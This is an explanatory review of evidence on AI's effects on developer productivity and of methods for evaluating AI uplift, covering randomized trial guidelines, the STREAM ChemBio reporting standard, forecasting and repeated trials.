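| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The total for releases excludes agents working alone, so the 30% is more fairly compared with the rise in commits excluding those agents, which was about 145%. The release estimates also cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a small minority of the sample. Even so, the gap between 145% and 30% is too large to dismiss.

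Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, so faster coding soon runs up against work that hasn't become faster. In their type of model, even unlimited output at one stage can raise the final output only by a limited factor:

largest possible factor = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that goes to the stage AI speeds up, and σ measures how easily that stage's output can replace human work later on. They estimate σ at 0.25. If coding makes up half the cost, the factor is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so infinitely fast coding would raise final output by only about 26%.

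The gains shrink further when measured by use. The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces, by a lot in some, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

These averages also count every developer equally, however much they produce. The least active quarter of autocomplete users raised their commits by 85%, from an average of 0.9 a week, while the most active quarter raised theirs by 21%, from 24.4 a week. Weighting the four groups by how many commits they make reduces the average gain from about 38% to about 23%, which is the more useful figure for an employer who pays for output.

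Developers may also adopt new tools when they are getting busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, the team applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. If all of that increase is bias, correcting for it would leave most of the 109% gain from agents but remove much of the 36% gain from autocomplete. Randomized field experiments by Cui and colleagues with the same autocomplete tool gave similar results, which makes such a large bias unlikely.

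### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He et al. studied told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

That 2.09-fold increase combines the effects of AI and of the order. To separate them, the team compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by about 50% at the levels of use they had reached by April 2026.

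Several findings suggest that developers didn't simply respond to the order. Output changed by only about 10% around the announcement. Developers who never adopted AI faced the same target. Developers could have reached it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The most ambitious engineers may have adopted AI and changed their working habits in the same month, and comparing dates can't separate the two effects. Stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give an effect of 14% to 18%, and neither figure is significant at the 5% level. The 50% estimate relies on the link between accumulated AI use and output, but either could cause the other. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, but they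 seem too confident in the lower limit. The company could have learned much more by randomly choosing which teams got the target first and, separately, which got AI first.

The target also didn't measure what happened after engineers submitted their code. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage could have gone unnoticed.

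A trial that gave AI to one engineer in ten wouldn't have overloaded the reviewers. Its estimate could be accurate for those engineers but too optimistic for a company-wide launch, and reweighting wouldn't reveal the problem.

The two studies of developers also differ on why gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that gains for developers who adopted the agent Claude Code within three weeks of its launch fell and levelled off under the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early autocomplete users, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise, so the team credits better models more than practice. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with accumulated use, and AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases. But only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the study's method can't detect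 a benefit that reaches everyone in the same month. Either better models or practice could still be the main cause.

### What guidelines can fix

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns advice from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering into 33 guidelines. Following them reduces many of the threats to validity but does not fully remove any.

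| Threat | What the guidelines recommend | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination and non-use | Log actual AI use, compare people by assigned arm, and estimate the effect among users as a check | Logs on study devices miss a private phone |
| Differences in skill | Measure AI literacy and expertise before random assignment | Groups that nobody recruited stay missing |
| Selective reporting | Register one main outcome and the analysis plan in advance | The registered outcome may be a poor one |
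| Biased grading | Use independent graders, hide the arm and check that graders agree | Writing style can reveal the arm |
| Changing models | Fix the version and record any change | The fixed version goes out of date |
| Commercial interests | Disclose funding, free model access and who controls publication | A company can decide not to run a trial |

Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggest a post-study amnesty, an inexpensive remedy for contamination that lets control participants admit to using AI without losing their pay.

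One of the most useful items is a template for stating results, which requires researchers to name the population, the task, the type of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. The main result of the 2025 biology trial would then read roughly as follows: among 153 novices in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate for the core sequence by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9), compared with internet access alone. This wording makes it clear that the result is not a claim about experts or 2026 models.

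The guidelines also call for a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. With 55 people per arm, a trial has about a 74% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation at the usual threshold, but only about a 41% chance at the stricter one. For claims about productivity, having fewer false positives may be worth that loss. In a misuse trial, the stricter threshold could cause researchers to miss a real danger, so they should apply it only to claims of benefit, or judge safety by the upper limit of the confidence interval.

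The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research. The guidelines are also demanding, because a small team can't easily test several subgroups at the stricter threshold, and the paper warns against adopting only some of the rules.

### What a reporting standard can fix

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for how developers report benchmark tests, in which a model answers questions alone. The criteria don't cover uplift trials, for which the standard gives only preliminary advice in an appendix. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scores recent model reports against these criteria, so it leaves out uplift trials too. A company can therefore score well while reporting almost nothing about how it ran a trial with people.

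Several of the criteria would apply easily to uplift trials. Developers should say what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance with a credible outsider. They should also report how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can read them and confirm that they exist.

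One threshold in the standard's sample texts seems too high. The fictional company in the sample treats a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points as one of five warning signs, and three signs together would raise the risk level. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, at least 35% would have to succeed with the model, seven times as many, before this sign counted.

The standard measures how clearly developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. Full disclosure would let readers see that a trial had ten people per arm, no control group or an impossible task, but it wouldn't improve the estimate. Readers can sometimes correct for a known problem, such as an unusual mix of participants, but they can't recover the results of people who never took part.

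### Forecasts and repeated trials

Researchers can test whether a trial's result holds in deployment by registering a forecast beforehand. In the example of trained and untrained users, they would publish the predicted gain of 8 points, with its margin of error, before the launch. If real users gained only 3 points and the difference was too large to be chance, at least one assumption behind the forecast would be wrong, and the researchers could check the mix of users, the model version and the tasks in turn.

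One expert told Paskov and colleagues that before a study starts, researchers should also ask specialists and decision-makers what each possible result would mean in the real world. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers predict how much a model's performance will improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over 12 to 24 months if its weights are public. Such forecasts can't replace a trial, since those made for the 2025 biology trial were far too optimistic.

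Repeated trials are a better guide than a single trial to whether an effect will hold elsewhere. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, when researchers in the social and behavioural sciences repeat a study with new participants, the effect is typically less than half its original size. There is little reason to expect first results about AI to replicate better.

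Suppose five organisations run the same protocol with 100 people per arm and find uplifts of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would produce a smaller spread, so the true effect probably differs between organisations. The average uplift is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The plausible range for the uplift at a sixth organisation is much wider, roughly −4 to +20 points. A single trial with 500 people per arm might also find 8 points, with a margin of only 2.5, but that margin would apply only to the organisation where it was run.

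The protocol has to keep the tasks, control condition, scoring and instructions the same while the participants and locations vary. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether results differ because of the participants or the study methods. Repeating a study is costly because researchers must recruit new participants, whereas a benchmark can run on a new model within hours. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues propose that organisations share the cost through common libraries of tasks. Those tasks would need protection, because a model trained on published solutions could make its users look more capable than they would be on a new problem.
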